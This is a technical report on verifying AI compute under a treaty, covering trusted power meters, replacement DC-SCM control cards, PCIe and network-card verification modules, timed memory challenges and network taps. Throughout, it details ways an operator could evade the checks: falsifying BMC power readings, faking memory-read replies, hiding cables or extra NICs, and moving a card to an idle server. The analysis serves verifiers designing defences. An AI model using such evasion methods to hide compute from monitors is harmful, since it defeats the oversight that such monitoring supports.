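Small errors in falsified power readings are harder to detect. The DGX H100 in NVIDIA's example has a maximum power of 10,200 W. If the meter and the comparison had a combined error of 2%, about 200 W could go undetected, which is enough to run one GPU well above idle. Across 1,000 servers, that would be about 200 kW, or the maximum power of about 20 servers. Calibrating each meter and server together would reduce the error.

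A check on the whole server's power is less precise because the prover can attribute unexplained power to the fans, CPUs and storage. In an example report for the DGX B200, the GPU baseboard draws only 736 W of the system's 2,181 W. A meter on the baseboard's own supply would exclude the other 1,445 W.

The baseboard figures also allow a more detailed check. Parts other than the GPUs use 222 W of the 736 W, which leaves 514 W for eight GPUs, or about 64 W each. This matches NVIDIA's separate example reading for a single GPU. If the BMC reported these numbers but an independent meter showed 6,000 W entering the baseboard, at least one of the reported numbers must be false.

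This second meter could be fairly easy to install in HGX servers whose baseboard receives its 54 V supply through cables instead of its edge connectors. A clamp sensor fits around a cable and measures the current from its magnetic field, so the cable doesn't have to be cut. The total current is about 127 A at the baseboard's maximum of 6,860 W. Servers that use the edge connectors, Huawei's boards and NVIDIA's newer racks would need a different sensor, so this more precise meter would no longer be one standard part.

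The verifier would also need to protect the meter and find every power source. If the server had a hidden second supply, even a perfect meter on the main cable would understate its power use. Inspectors can look for extra cables, and an enclosure could stop anyone from adding them later.

A trusted meter measures the total power but not how much each accelerator drew. If four GPUs each drew 700 W and four were almost idle, the BMC could report that all eight were about half busy, and the total would still match. Direct sensors for every accelerator would fix this, but they would have to fit each vendor's boards, which would remove much of the advantage of using the management port.

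Once the verifier has a trusted power meter, the BMC mainly adds an untrusted breakdown of power use by accelerator, along with temperatures, inventory and access to signed firmware reports. The meter alone would be enough to confirm that servers are off, as the draft treaty would sometimes require.

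## Could the module replace the OCP secure control module?

In some servers the BMC sits on a removable card called the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), an Open Compute Project standard. A verification module could take that card's place, and the verifier would then get readings from a controller that both sides had inspected instead of from the prover's own BMC. The module would mount and draw power through the card's edge connector, the DC-SCI, but each host board needs its own firmware settings and matching logic. The main limitation is that the accelerators' data doesn't pass through the card.

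### Why the BMC moved off the motherboard

Memory and PCIe signals have become so fast that host boards need expensive circuit-board material and many layers of wiring, which the BMC does not need. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) reports that the host board in the internet company's own servers needs at least 14 layers, while 8 or 10 layers of a cheaper material are enough for the BMC and its related parts. PCIe 5.0 runs at 32 billion transfers a second on each lane, but Cloudflare's BMC chip, ASPEED's AST2600, supports only 5 billion.

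A separate card also lets companies change the management and security parts without changing the rest of the server. A server maker can give each large customer a different card without redesigning the motherboard. An operator can reuse a card in the next generation of servers, or replace it when security requirements change. Installing new cards to comply with a treaty would be roughly the kind of change the design was intended to allow.

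Besides the BMC, the card has a root of trust and a trusted platform module (TPM). The root of trust is a chip that checks firmware signatures before the BMC and the CPUs can start. The TPM stores keys and records which software has started.

### Project Argus, a published design

Cloudflare and Lenovo developed Project Argus, a card that follows version 2.0 of the DC-SCM standard. *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes the card pin by pin.

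Argus uses the horizontal external form of the card, which lies flat in line with the host board and has a faceplate at the front or rear of the server. The circuit board is 1.57 mm thick. Other cards stand upright, and the working group planned two vertical forms for version 2.1, according to the Open Compute Project's *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023). The group also asked for comments on an internal card that wouldn't have to sit against the server's outer wall. A verification module may therefore need several board shapes even if the electronics stay the same.

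To remove an Argus card, a technician opens the server, lifts a tab on the card's rail, undoes a screw and pulls the card out. The card doesn't support removal while the power is on, so each replacement requires shutting down the server. This is inconvenient but takes much less work than moving eight accelerators and their coolers.

The DC-SCI connector has 168 contacts. Argus uses them as follows:

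| Signals | What they do in Argus | What a verifier could learn or check |
|---|---|---|
| LTPI (a tunnelling link) | Packs many slow on/off signals into four pairs of wires between the card and the host board | Resets, power status and requests to slow down |
| I2C and I3C | Connect the BMC to the host board over 14 two-wire buses | Readings from power supplies, voltage regulators and other parts |
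| eSPI | Connects the CPUs to the BMC | Messages between them |
| SPI and QSPI | Let the CPUs read startup firmware stored on the card and use the TPM | Which startup firmware the CPUs load |
| USB 2.0 | Connects the CPUs to the BMC and to a port on the faceplate | Management data |
| PCIe | Provides two single-lane links to the BMC, with five more lanes unused | Possibly the accelerators' memory |
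| JTAG | Programs logic chips on the host board and gives access to CPU debugging | The state of those chips |
| NC-SI | Lets the BMC share the server's network card | Management traffic |
| UART | Carries text consoles | Startup and error messages |

A BMC on a motherboard can also get most of this information. The startup firmware is a useful addition because the CPUs in this design fetch it from the card. A jointly inspected card could check the firmware before the CPUs run it and sign a record of the result. But it couldn't establish what software the prover loaded later unless the startup firmware checked that software too.

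The card gets 12 V from the host board through four pins. Nguyen and colleagues put the maximum at 4.4 A and 19.8 W, but 4.4 A at 12 V is 52.8 W, so the figures are inconsistent. They also warn that the card's maximum is more than many power supplies can deliver on standby. Planning for 20 W therefore seems safer, and the verification processor would have to share that with the BMC and the other chips. This might leave enough power for a processor that used 6 W, but not for one that needed tens of watts.

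The 12 V supply stays on when the CPUs are off, so the module could keep working then. Argus also has an input for a switch that detects when someone opens the server. A small battery powers this circuit, so the card can record an opening even when the server is unplugged. The switch is on the prover's hardware, though, and someone with enough time could hold it closed.

### What changed between versions

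The Open Compute Project released version 2.0 of the card specification in July 2022, together with a specification for LTPI. Version 2.0 reassigned the pins, so a card designed for 1.0 may not work in a host board designed for 2.0.

Small differences matter because a card that followed the wrong draft of the pin assignments could put too high a voltage on a chip. According to the change log in *DC-SCI Pin Definition*, the spreadsheet that assigns the pins, engineers noticed in June 2021 that two wires of one bus were at 3.3 V while the other five were at 1.8 V. They corrected this by swapping pins on opposite sides of the connector. The next day they changed two other buses from 1.8 V to 1.0 or 1.2 V, partly because some companies had asked for a mix.

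In the log, companies also ask for different uses of the same pins. One company wanted to reverse the direction of two USB links, which is described there as "very atypical". The engineers often accepted such requests by listing an alternative function for the pin. In version 2.0, for example, one group of pins can carry PCIe, a second LTPI link or a display signal. So two companies can follow the same version and still build a card and a host board that don't work together.

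The 2.1 "Type 1" pinout is an attempt to fix this. It assigns one function to each pin that offers several and leaves unneeded pins unconnected. The Open Compute Project's *OCP DC-SCM r2p1 v1p1 RC2-based HCC Type 1 Ver1p0* (2024; unofficial copy posted online) limits Type 1 to servers with one to four CPUs on a single host board and excludes designs in which one card serves two separate nodes. Other servers can follow version 2.1 without being Type 1, so a verifier would need to know the pinout as well as the version number.

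The manufacturer Flex (2025) sells one card for version 2.0 and another for 2.1 Type 1. According to Flex, both have the same BMC chip and root of trust, but each needs a host board with the matching pinout. A verification module would probably also need at least these two versions, though they could share most of the design.

Version 2.1 seems to be the latest. Flex and Antmicro (2025), which designed a card with reprogrammable hardware, both presented 2.1 cards as new in October 2025. Version 2.2 appears once in the unofficial copy of the Type 1 sheet, but this is probably a typing error, since another line in the sheet and *DC-SCI Pin Definition* (2024) both give the version as 2.1.

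### Why a card that fits may still not work

The connector's shape comes from a general standard, SNIA's *Protocol Agnostic Multi-Lane High Speed Connector* (2024). As "protocol agnostic" suggests, the connector can carry many kinds of signal, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the boards can communicate. Even with the right pinout, the card and host board have to start in the right order. In Argus the sequence is:

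1. The host board detects the card and supplies 12 V.
2. The root of trust checks its own firmware, then the BMC's and the CPUs' startup firmware.
3. The BMC starts and reads a memory chip that identifies the host board.
4. If the BMC recognises the board, the card sends an enable signal and the board turns on its standby circuits.
5. The board signals that its voltages are stable, and the card releases it from reset.
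6. The BMC allows the server to turn on, and a logic chip on the host board starts the CPUs.

If the BMC doesn't recognise the host board, it loads a basic configuration, runs the fans at 80% and stops the sequence. So even an electrically compatible verification module could leave the server off if that server wasn't on the module's list of recognised hosts.

The logic chips on the two boards must also use the same signal numbering on the LTPI link. Argus defines 40 numbered positions, 16 for urgent signals and 24 for slower ones, although many are spare. One position carries a request to slow the server down, and others carry resets. If the host board used a different numbering, the card could reset the server by mistake or miss a warning.

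The BMC firmware has to include the location of each sensor and instructions for controlling the fans. In an AI server, it also has to communicate with the controller on the accelerator baseboard. A mistake in the fan settings could overheat eight accelerators.

Cloudflare's approach makes this more manageable. It uses a single OpenBMC firmware image for several kinds of server, and the image automatically loads a description of the host board. A verification module could do the same. Each new server model would need a new description and perhaps a change to the logic, but the circuit board could stay the same. Inspectors would have to review these changes, and server makers would have to supply the information for them.

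Cloudflare and Lenovo published the schematics, parts list and mechanical drawings for the Argus card, which would give inspectors a good start. However, details of its two ASPEED chips and of Lattice's LTPI logic remain proprietary. The root of trust also doesn't check the logic chip's program, though that chip has its own secure boot. A card for a treaty would need more open replacements for these parts, or both sides would have to agree to trust them.

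### The flexHEG case for replacing the card

Petrie and Aarne list the DC-SCM among the existing parts that could become a flexHEG's guarantee processor. It would be fairly easy to replace and already has access to readings such as power use. Replacing it is also less likely to slow the accelerators down than replacing a network card, because they don't send their data through the DC-SCM.

This argument holds for performance, but the server still depends on the card to start. A faulty verification module would keep the server and its accelerators off. The module would also have to do the card's work, which would make it larger and harder to inspect than a device that only collects evidence.

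Controlling the startup sequence could also let the card enforce limits. In Argus, when the card withdraws its enable signal, the host board turns off all its own power supplies. A verification module could use this to keep a server off after a violation. But the enable signal is a voltage on one pin, and a prover openly leaving a treaty could supply that voltage from elsewhere. The module would be a reliable off switch only with an enclosure around the server.

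Petrie and Aarne describe the card in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack as slightly smaller than the standard, with the same electrical interfaces. They quote NVIDIA as calling its design "10% smaller than the current standard". This supports the difference in size, though it isn't clear whether the 10% refers to length, width or area. The quotation doesn't mention the electrical interfaces, so that part of the claim still needs confirmation from NVIDIA's drawings or pin list.

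If the interfaces do match, a module built to NVIDIA's smaller size might also work in standard slots with a different bracket. A standard-size card might not fit in the NVL72. Space could be a problem. Argus already had to use a USB socket for its text console because its faceplate had too little room.

### Could the card read the accelerators' memory?

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that the card might be able to read HBM, because NVIDIA lets other devices access its accelerators' memory directly over PCIe. This would make the card far more useful, since a verifier could compare the memory's contents with the model the prover claimed to be running.

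The link in Argus is narrow and slow. One PCIe lane connects the host's CPUs to the BMC, with the CPUs in control. A second lane connects them the other way round, with the BMC in control. The connector allows PCIe 5.0 speeds, but the AST2600 supports only PCIe 2.0. At 5 billion transfers a second, with 10 bits sent for every 8 bits of data, one lane carries

5 × 8/10 = 4 gigabits, or 0.5 gigabytes, a second.

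Eight accelerators with 80 GB each hold 640 GB. Reading all of it over this lane would take 640 GB ÷ 0.5 GB/s = 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes. The table compares this with faster links, ignoring packet headers.

| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to read 640 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lane of PCIe 2.0, as in Argus | 0.5 GB/s | 21 minutes |
| 1 lane of PCIe 5.0 | 3.9 GB/s | 2.7 minutes |
| 4 lanes of PCIe 5.0 | 15.8 GB/s | 41 seconds |
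| 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0 | 63 GB/s | 10 seconds |

The four-lane option is worth considering because the DC-SCI connector already has pins for it. Argus leaves them unconnected, and other designs can use them for something else. A new card could use all four lanes if the host board had the wiring, but a retrofit can't add that wiring. The connector has only seven PCIe lanes, so a 16-lane link would need a different attachment point.

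None of these links is fast enough to make a consistent copy of memory while the accelerators are working. At 3 terabytes a second, an H100 could overwrite all 80 GB of its memory in about 27 milliseconds, so even a 10-second copy could mix data from different moments in the computation. The prover would have to pause the accelerators during the copy. Pausing for 21 minutes once a day would take up 1.5% of their time, while a 10-second pause would be negligible.

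The module would also have to store, send or process the data it reads. The BMC in Argus has 1 GB of memory and a 1-gigabit-per-second network port. Sending 640 GB through that port would take about 85 minutes, four times as long as reading it. A better module could hash the data as it arrived and keep only the hash.

The slow link doesn't rule out memory checks, because sampling would avoid most of the delay. The prover would first commit to what each part of the memory contains. The module would then pick 1,000 random 4-kilobyte pieces, which would take about 8 milliseconds to transfer at 0.5 GB/s. If 1% of the memory didn't match the commitment, the chance of missing every wrong piece would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

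The route is a bigger problem than the speed. The card's requests go to the host's CPUs, which have to forward them to the accelerators, sometimes through a PCIe switch. The prover controls this equipment and, as Petrie and Aarne warn, may be able to fake the replies, for example by returning an innocent model's contents from another memory. Random sampling doesn't help if the same device can fake every reply.

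Another obstacle is that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects a workload from the server's operator, currently blocks direct memory access by other companies' devices, according to Petrie and Aarne. NVIDIA might have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. Until it does, the verifier would have to choose between that protection and memory checks from the card.

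### Which AI servers have the card?

Whether a server has a DC-SCM depends on its host board, not its accelerators. The same host board can often serve baseboards from different accelerator companies, so one verification module could in principle cover NVIDIA, AMD and Intel accelerators in servers that use the same host board. This is an advantage over the module sockets, where each company's design needs a different adapter.

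Lenovo's *System I/O board replacement* identifies the system I/O board in the SR680a V3, a server for eight accelerators, as a DC-SCM and explains how to remove and install it. Lenovo's *System I/O board (DC-SCM) replacement* does the same for another server. The card is therefore replaceable, but whether another manufacturer's card would work there depends on the pinout and firmware.

The NVL72 is the most important case for frontier AI. Its trays have a place at the front for a secure control module, so operators could replace it without disturbing the accelerators or their coolant pipes. The uncertainty about the card's size and interfaces therefore matters a lot.

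For AMD and Intel, the evidence mostly shows support for the standard. Intel says it co-created DC-SCM and the wider family of modular server standards around it. According to the Open Compute Project, engineers from Intel, AMD and Dell led groups working on that family in 2023. But a company can support a standard without using it in every product, and many servers with AMD Instinct or Intel Gaudi accelerators come from other manufacturers, so a verifier would have to check whether each server model uses it.

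Electronic Design names Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as adopters of the card, but doesn't establish how many of their AI servers have one. More suppliers are also entering the market. Besides Flex, the chip company Axiado has published its own version 2.0 design, described in *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023).

Some Huawei servers have the company's iBMC controller on a removable card, but that card isn't necessarily a DC-SCM. There seems to be no public evidence that it uses the DC-SCI pinout, so its connector, voltages and startup signals could all be different. Building a module for Huawei would probably require a separate circuit board and access to Huawei's design information. CloudMatrix384 is a harder case because its Qingtian network card also manages the node.

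DC-SCM could reduce the number of module designs needed for non-Huawei servers, but it isn't yet a shared attachment point for an agreement between the United States and China. Older servers with the BMC soldered to the motherboard would also need another solution.

### How far could a verifier trust the readings?

Replacing the secure control module with the verifier's card would stop the prover from falsifying readings by changing the BMC's firmware. The card would also request firmware signatures directly from the accelerators where the hardware allowed it.

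The prover would still own the sensors and the controller on the accelerator baseboard. The prover could change that controller's firmware, alter a voltage regulator or put a small device on an I2C bus to replace the readings. This takes more work than editing BMC software, but the buses are slow and the messages are simple, so a state could probably do it.

Network traffic and accelerator memory are harder to account for because the card is off the main data path. A prover can feed false readings to a DC-SCM while the accelerators keep running at full speed, whereas bypassing an interlock requires another route for the data. A lack of suspicious readings is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened, unless data from a trusted power meter or another independent source supports the same conclusion.

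A prover could also connect the verifier's card to the wrong machine. Argus identifies the host board from a memory chip, which someone could copy, and cryptographic authentication of the board is optional. The prover might move the card to an idle server, or to a small device that imitates a server, and run the real server with an ordinary card. Mandatory authentication would help, as would a tamper-evident enclosure around the card and server.

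The prover would also be reluctant, for security reasons, to give a card specified by its rivals the BMC's remote control over a server. One compromise is to keep the prover's BMC and put the verification processor beside it, where the root of trust is now. The root of trust in Argus already checks the BMC's firmware and can monitor and filter some of its buses, including the ones Nguyen and colleagues suggest for power supplies and voltage regulators. A verification processor in that position could record the readings before the BMC could change them, without having its own remote console.

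## Could the module use a PCIe slot or take the network card's place?

In many NVIDIA servers, a verification module could use a spare PCIe slot or replace the network card (NIC), and in either position it could observe far more than a secure control module can. From the PCIe slot, it could read the accelerators' memory if the prover's software cooperates. In place of the NIC, it would also handle the data that servers exchange. But Intel's Gaudi modules have their own network ports, and Huawei's Ascend accelerators appear to as well, so traffic between those servers doesn't pass through a card that a verifier could replace.

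### How a card reads an accelerator's memory

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write memory without the CPU copying the data. NVIDIA calls its version for other companies' devices GPUDirect RDMA. The developer manual *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) lists network, video and storage adapters as examples of such devices. NVIDIA has also demonstrated the feature with an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, but on a small embedded computer rather than an AI server.

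Each PCIe device has its own range of addresses, and an accelerator can make parts of its memory readable through that range. A read takes four steps:

1. A program on the server reserves some accelerator memory and passes its address to the card's driver.
2. The card's driver asks NVIDIA's driver to pin this memory, which keeps it in place until the card has finished.
3. NVIDIA's driver returns a list of PCIe addresses, usually in blocks of 64 kilobytes.
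4. The card sends read requests to those addresses, and the accelerator returns the data.

According to NVIDIA, a device maker needs only a few straightforward changes to its driver to support this. But the prover's software carries out the first three steps, which creates a problem for a verifier. NVIDIA's driver normally lets only the program that owns a piece of memory share it, so a prover could share the memory that holds an approved model and keep the rest off the list. Random sampling would not reveal the omission, because the module can only sample addresses on the list.

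The module would also need the prover to pause the work at agreed points, because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee a consistent view of memory while a program on the accelerator is using it.

### Which slot would the module use?

A standard 16-lane PCIe slot suits a verification module well. It supplies up to 75 W, enough for a processor that needs tens of watts, and is the same in servers from different manufacturers. A drive bay is easier to reach but supplies only around 25 W and usually has four lanes, so reading the same memory would take about four times as long.

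The slot's position matters too. GPUDirect RDMA requires the card and the accelerator to share a root complex, the part of the system that connects a group of PCIe devices to a CPU. NVIDIA distinguishes three routes:

| Route between the card and the accelerator | Result |
|---|---|
| Only PCIe switches | Best performance |
| One CPU | Works, but reads can be very slow on some CPUs |
| The link between two CPUs | May be extremely slow or unreliable |

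Servers with eight accelerators typically have two CPUs, each connected to four accelerators. Such a server would probably need at least two verification cards, and more if every card had to share a switch with the accelerators it reads.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 has no ordinary row of card slots, but Petrie and Aarne point out that each tray has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. A module there would stay clear of the accelerators and their coolant pipes. However, these trays use Arm CPUs, and NVIDIA's manual doesn't guarantee that GPUDirect RDMA will work on Arm systems outside its embedded products, so someone would have to test a third-party card in a tray.

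If such a card were compromised, it could try to read or change data elsewhere in the server, including the prover's model weights. Servers can guard against this with an IOMMU, which translates memory addresses and limits which ones each device can access, but GPUDirect RDMA works only if the operator switches the IOMMU off or sets it to pass addresses through unchanged. The prover would therefore want to check everything the card sends out, for example by recomputing each hash before it reaches the verifier.

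### When are memory reads blocked or false?

NVIDIA's confidential computing modes, including Protected PCIe, don't support GPUDirect RDMA (NVIDIA, 2025). In confidential mode, a firewall in the H100 stops other devices from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory.

According to NVIDIA, the operator can switch confidential computing mode on or off with commands from the host. A treaty could therefore require operators to leave it off, and failed reads by the module would reveal a violation. But cloud customers who depend on confidential computing would lose some of their protection.

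As with the secure control module, a read could succeed but return false data, because a device on the route could substitute the contents of some other memory. This is harder if the card is on the same PCIe switch as the accelerator, since there are fewer components between them, but the prover still owns the switch. Petrie and Aarne leave open how a verifier could gain more confidence in PCIe reads.

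### Do AMD and Huawei offer the same access?

AMD's accelerator driver also lets network cards read and write Instinct memory directly. It can do this through PeerDirect, NVIDIA's interface for connecting its network adapters to other devices' memory. Linux has a general format, dma-buf, for sharing memory between drivers, and NVIDIA's software can export accelerator memory in this format on supported systems. One card could therefore plausibly support both companies' accelerators, with a different software component for each.

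For Huawei's CloudMatrix384, the closest equivalent is the memory its processors share over UnifiedBus. A PCIe card can't join that network, so it would need Huawei's driver to make an NPU's memory readable over PCIe. The Atlas 800I A2 would be a sensible server to test this on, because its NPUs already work as ordinary PCIe devices. Until someone runs that test, it's uncertain whether a memory-reading card for NVIDIA servers will work with Ascend.

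### Can a verifier test memory with timed questions?

Memory challenges could address both hidden memory and false replies. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a challenge as a timed question that a machine must answer about its own contents. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and presents the design as a working draft.

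A verifier could use challenges to confirm that particular data is present. Suppose the prover claims that a server holds a certain model. The verifier asks for a random piece of the model and measures how long the answer takes. If the server has to fetch the piece from elsewhere, the answer arrives late. Cankaya gives these approximate times:

| Location of the data | Time to fetch it |
|---|---|
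| Memory in the same server | 0.07–0.2 microseconds |
| Memory in another server, over a fast network | 1–2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3 microseconds |

The verifier can detect these differences only if the connection's delay is steady. In one set of PCIe measurements that Cankaya cites, 99.9% of responses fell within 80 nanoseconds of each other. A detour of 1 microsecond is about 12 times that long and should be easy to detect. Cankaya also allows for noise in the low hundreds of nanoseconds. If the noise were 300 nanoseconds, the detour would be only about three times as long, and the verifier might need many answers to detect it reliably.

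Challenges can also show that no memory is free:

1. The verifier fills all the memory with random data that the prover cannot compress.
2. The verifier asks for pieces from random positions and times the answers.
3. If the prover has kept some memory for something else, the missing random data has to come from another place, and some answers arrive late.

With 1,000 questions, the verifier has a 95% chance of hitting a missing region that makes up 0.3% of the memory, or 240 MB of an 80 GB accelerator. The procedure also erases the memory's previous contents. To use a model afterwards, the prover would have to load it into the server again, and a module on the network could record it.

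Cankaya estimates that filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. For example, 256 accelerators with 80 GB each hold about 20 terabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link. Filling the memory once a week would take less than 0.3% of the accelerators' time, but would interrupt any long job.

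The verifier has to test all the memory that can respond equally quickly at the same time. An HGX server's CPUs have their own large memory, and a response from it might not arrive noticeably later than one from the accelerator's memory, so the verifier would have to fill both. In CloudMatrix384, fetching data from another node adds less than a microsecond, so the verifier might have to fill the whole machine's memory at once or physically disconnect the nodes from each other. The method also depends on knowing how much memory is installed, because the test would miss data on a hidden memory board.

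A PCIe slot would be a good place for a module to send the questions from, because it is close to the AI chips. Most of the earlier methods that Cankaya reviews also measure from very close by. In SAGE, for example, a protected program on the server's CPU times a GPU that is one PCIe connection away. A proposal for a similar test on phones favored running it from the SIM card, because delays over the phone network varied too much.

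There is little test evidence from AI servers so far. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run memory-wiping experiments that Cankaya describes as early-stage. He knows of no demonstration in which a network probe used timing to tell one server's memory from another's. He treats memory challenges as an optional addition to monitoring network traffic, partly because a separate probe for every server would be expensive.

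### The case for replacing the network card

Petrie and Aarne think the NIC is the most promising component for outside developers to modify. It already handles the data that accelerators in different servers exchange, so it could serve as an interlock for that traffic. Modern NICs also have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can read accelerator memory by DMA. NICs are typically simpler than CPUs, so they have fewer weaknesses for an attacker to find.

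Amazon's Nitro system is the main example. Nitro cards take over security-sensitive work from the rest of the server, which helps keep customers' virtual machines separate. Amazon also uses its own NICs in its NVL72 systems, which is good evidence that a company other than NVIDIA can supply the network cards for a frontier AI server. But Amazon only has to trust its own design. A card for a treaty would have to match the performance of Amazon's cards and still be simple enough for two rival governments to inspect.

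Petrie and Aarne want the card to encrypt at least 800 gigabits a second, using a design that can later scale to 1,600. To keep the trusted part small, they would have the guarantee processor control the encryption circuits and read samples from a buffer that the traffic passes through, without having to run the rest of the NIC. They estimate that assessing existing NICs would take 2 to 4 person-years, and designing an open processor block for new ones would take 10 to 40.

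If encrypting everything proved too slow, the card could authenticate a random selection of data blocks. It would attach something that looked like a signature to every block, but only some would be real, and an attacker wouldn't know which. If one block in 100 had a real signature and the receiver checked all of those, an attacker who changed 300 blocks would go undetected with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. This would take much less computation than full encryption, but anyone on the network could still read the data.

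The NIC could also keep a running count of the operations that went into a model. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million sources would be about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. The card would also have to account for data from outside the cluster, because a prover could disguise the result of an earlier training run as new training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect such data, or the card could accept only data at least several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, a prover would need more than two years to chain 10^27 operations.

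Replacing the NIC would disrupt the data centre more than adding a card to an empty slot would. Large cloud companies use their own network hardware and their own protocols for setting up clusters, and Petrie and Aarne expect that changing these would be possible but costly. In some NVIDIA networks, the switches also add up results from several accelerators as the data passes through. If the NICs encrypted this data, the switches would need verification hardware too, or operators would lose this feature.

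The number of cards also adds to the cost. An NVL72 tray has four accelerators and four backend-network NICs, so a retrofit would need four verification cards per tray, one for each accelerator, plus a way to cover the frontend network.

A prover could try to bypass the verification card by installing an ordinary NIC beside it. Encryption would stop that server from exchanging readable data with servers that had only verification cards. But two servers with ordinary NICs could still communicate with each other, so inspectors would have to check for extra cards as well as extra cables.

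### Would one replacement card fit every server?

NICs come as standard PCIe cards, as part of a larger board, or as OCP NIC 3.0 cards, which follow an Open Compute Project standard and slide into a bay at the edge of the server.

| Format | Connection | Power | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PCIe card | 16 lanes | 75 W from the slot, more through a cable | A technician opens the server and swaps the card |
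| OCP NIC 3.0, small | Up to 16 lanes | Up to 80 W | Often possible from outside the server |
| OCP NIC 3.0, large | Up to 32 lanes | Up to 150 W | Often possible from outside the server |
| NIC built into a larger board | Depends on the manufacturer | From that board | May require replacing the whole board |

A small OCP card measures 76 × 115 mm and won't plug into an ordinary PCIe slot. A verification NIC would therefore need at least two board designs, though both could use the same chips because both formats connect to the server over PCIe. The small OCP card's main connector is from the same family as the secure control module's and also has 168 contacts, but the pins have different functions.

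Even a standard PCIe card can depend on more than its slot. NVIDIA's *PCI Express Interface* describes the connections of BlueField-3, a NIC with its own processors. Besides the 16-lane edge connector, the card has a socket for extra 12 V power, connectors that can carry another 16 PCIe lanes, and a separate link to the server's BMC. If an operator used that link to manage the server, a replacement card would have to provide it too. Some versions of BlueField-3 use the slot's 3.3 V supply and others don't, so a replacement would need to work in servers wired for either.

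NICs that are part of a larger board are the hardest to replace. NVIDIA's HGX B300 baseboard, for example, has eight ConnectX-8 NICs built in, so a verifier can't swap a card as in many H100 servers. Amazon's choice of NIC for its NVL72 systems shows that a large customer can order trays with a different NIC, but a technician might not be able to make the same change in trays that are already running.

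### Accelerators with built-in network ports

Intel confirms that each Gaudi2 module has 24 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits a second. Twenty-one connect to the other seven modules in the server, three to each, and the remaining three connect to other servers. An eight-module server therefore has 24 outgoing ports totalling 2.4 terabits a second, and none of this traffic needs to pass through a separate NIC. Gaudi 3 also has 24 ports per module, at twice the speed.

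A Gaudi server normally also has an ordinary NIC for storage and user traffic. A verification card could replace that NIC and record training data coming in and answers going out. It would miss the partial results that Gaudi modules send directly to other servers, which are the best evidence of which accelerators are working on the same model.

Huawei appears to use a similar arrangement. The original Ascend 910 has Ethernet ports on the chip. Each CloudMatrix384 node has one optical port per 910C for the RDMA network, which suggests that the ports belong to the accelerators and not to a shared network card. The 910B, released between these two chips, probably follows the same pattern, but inspectors should confirm this by tracing the connections from a server's network ports.

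| Accelerators | Route for traffic to other servers | What a replacement NIC could cover |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 in HGX servers | Separate NICs | Traffic between servers, storage and users |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | NICs in the tray | Traffic between racks, storage and users |
| AMD Instinct in eight-module servers | Separate NICs | Traffic between servers, storage and users |
| Intel Gaudi2 | Ports on each accelerator module | Storage and user traffic |
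| Huawei 910C in CloudMatrix384 | Probably ports on each accelerator | Storage, management and user traffic |

A verification NIC would therefore be most useful for NVIDIA and AMD. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the same card would reveal more about American clusters than about Chinese clusters that use Ascend. To verify Huawei's machines, the verifier would have to attach something to the cables instead.

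### Traffic that never reaches the network card

Even where the NIC is a separate card, it doesn't carry the scale-up traffic among the eight accelerators in an HGX server or the 72 in an NVL72.

The largest training runs are too big to hide in the NVL72 gap. If each accelerator averaged 10^15 operations a second, a rack would perform about 1.9 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy more than 500 racks for a month, and those racks would have to exchange data through their NICs. But a single rack could fine-tune a model or run a banned one, and if the model was already in memory, the NICs might carry little except short prompts and answers.

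Memory reads could help close this gap. Petrie and Aarne propose that the server's software announce how each block of accelerator memory is about to change. The NIC would then read some blocks by DMA and recompute a sample of the results, while checking the announced network traffic directly. They estimate that building the language for describing these changes and the checking system would take about 20 person-years.

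The NIC has an advantage over a card in a spare slot because it can use real traffic to check its memory reads. When an accelerator sends data to another server, the NIC itself often fetches that data from accelerator memory. A device that faked the contents of those addresses would corrupt the prover's own job, unless it could tell a verification read from an ordinary one. The prover could still try to fake data that never leaves the rack. Petrie and Aarne don't yet know how hard it would be to invent a consistent record when the network traffic is genuine but the memory reads are faked.

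## Could the module stay outside the server, on its network cables?

A verifier could leave the server unmodified and record its traffic with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Data centres almost always connect to the outside world by Ethernet over optical fibre, so one tap design could work on those connections whichever company made the accelerators. Taps between accelerators would reveal more about the workload, but some of those cables are copper, and many carry proprietary protocols.

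Unlike a replacement network card, a tap can also record traffic from accelerators that have their own network ports, such as Intel's Gaudi.

### How a tap holds the operator to its records

A tap can't simply send the verifier everything, because the prover's traffic contains trade secrets and customers' data. It sends hashes instead. Cankaya's system overview describes the process:

1. The tap computes a hash of each group of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier.
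2. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry hidden information.
3. The prover keeps the original data, or enough information to reproduce it exactly.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to enter the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
5. These computers hash the data and compare the result with the tap's hash. They then rerun the declared model on the recorded input to check that it gives the recorded output.

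Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet holds one token (a fragment of text). In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a model gives one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover needs a list that links the hash to both prompts. If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright.

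The prover would have to store a lot of data, but this isn't very expensive. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing text and its packaging would take up 1,260 petabytes in the worst case. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

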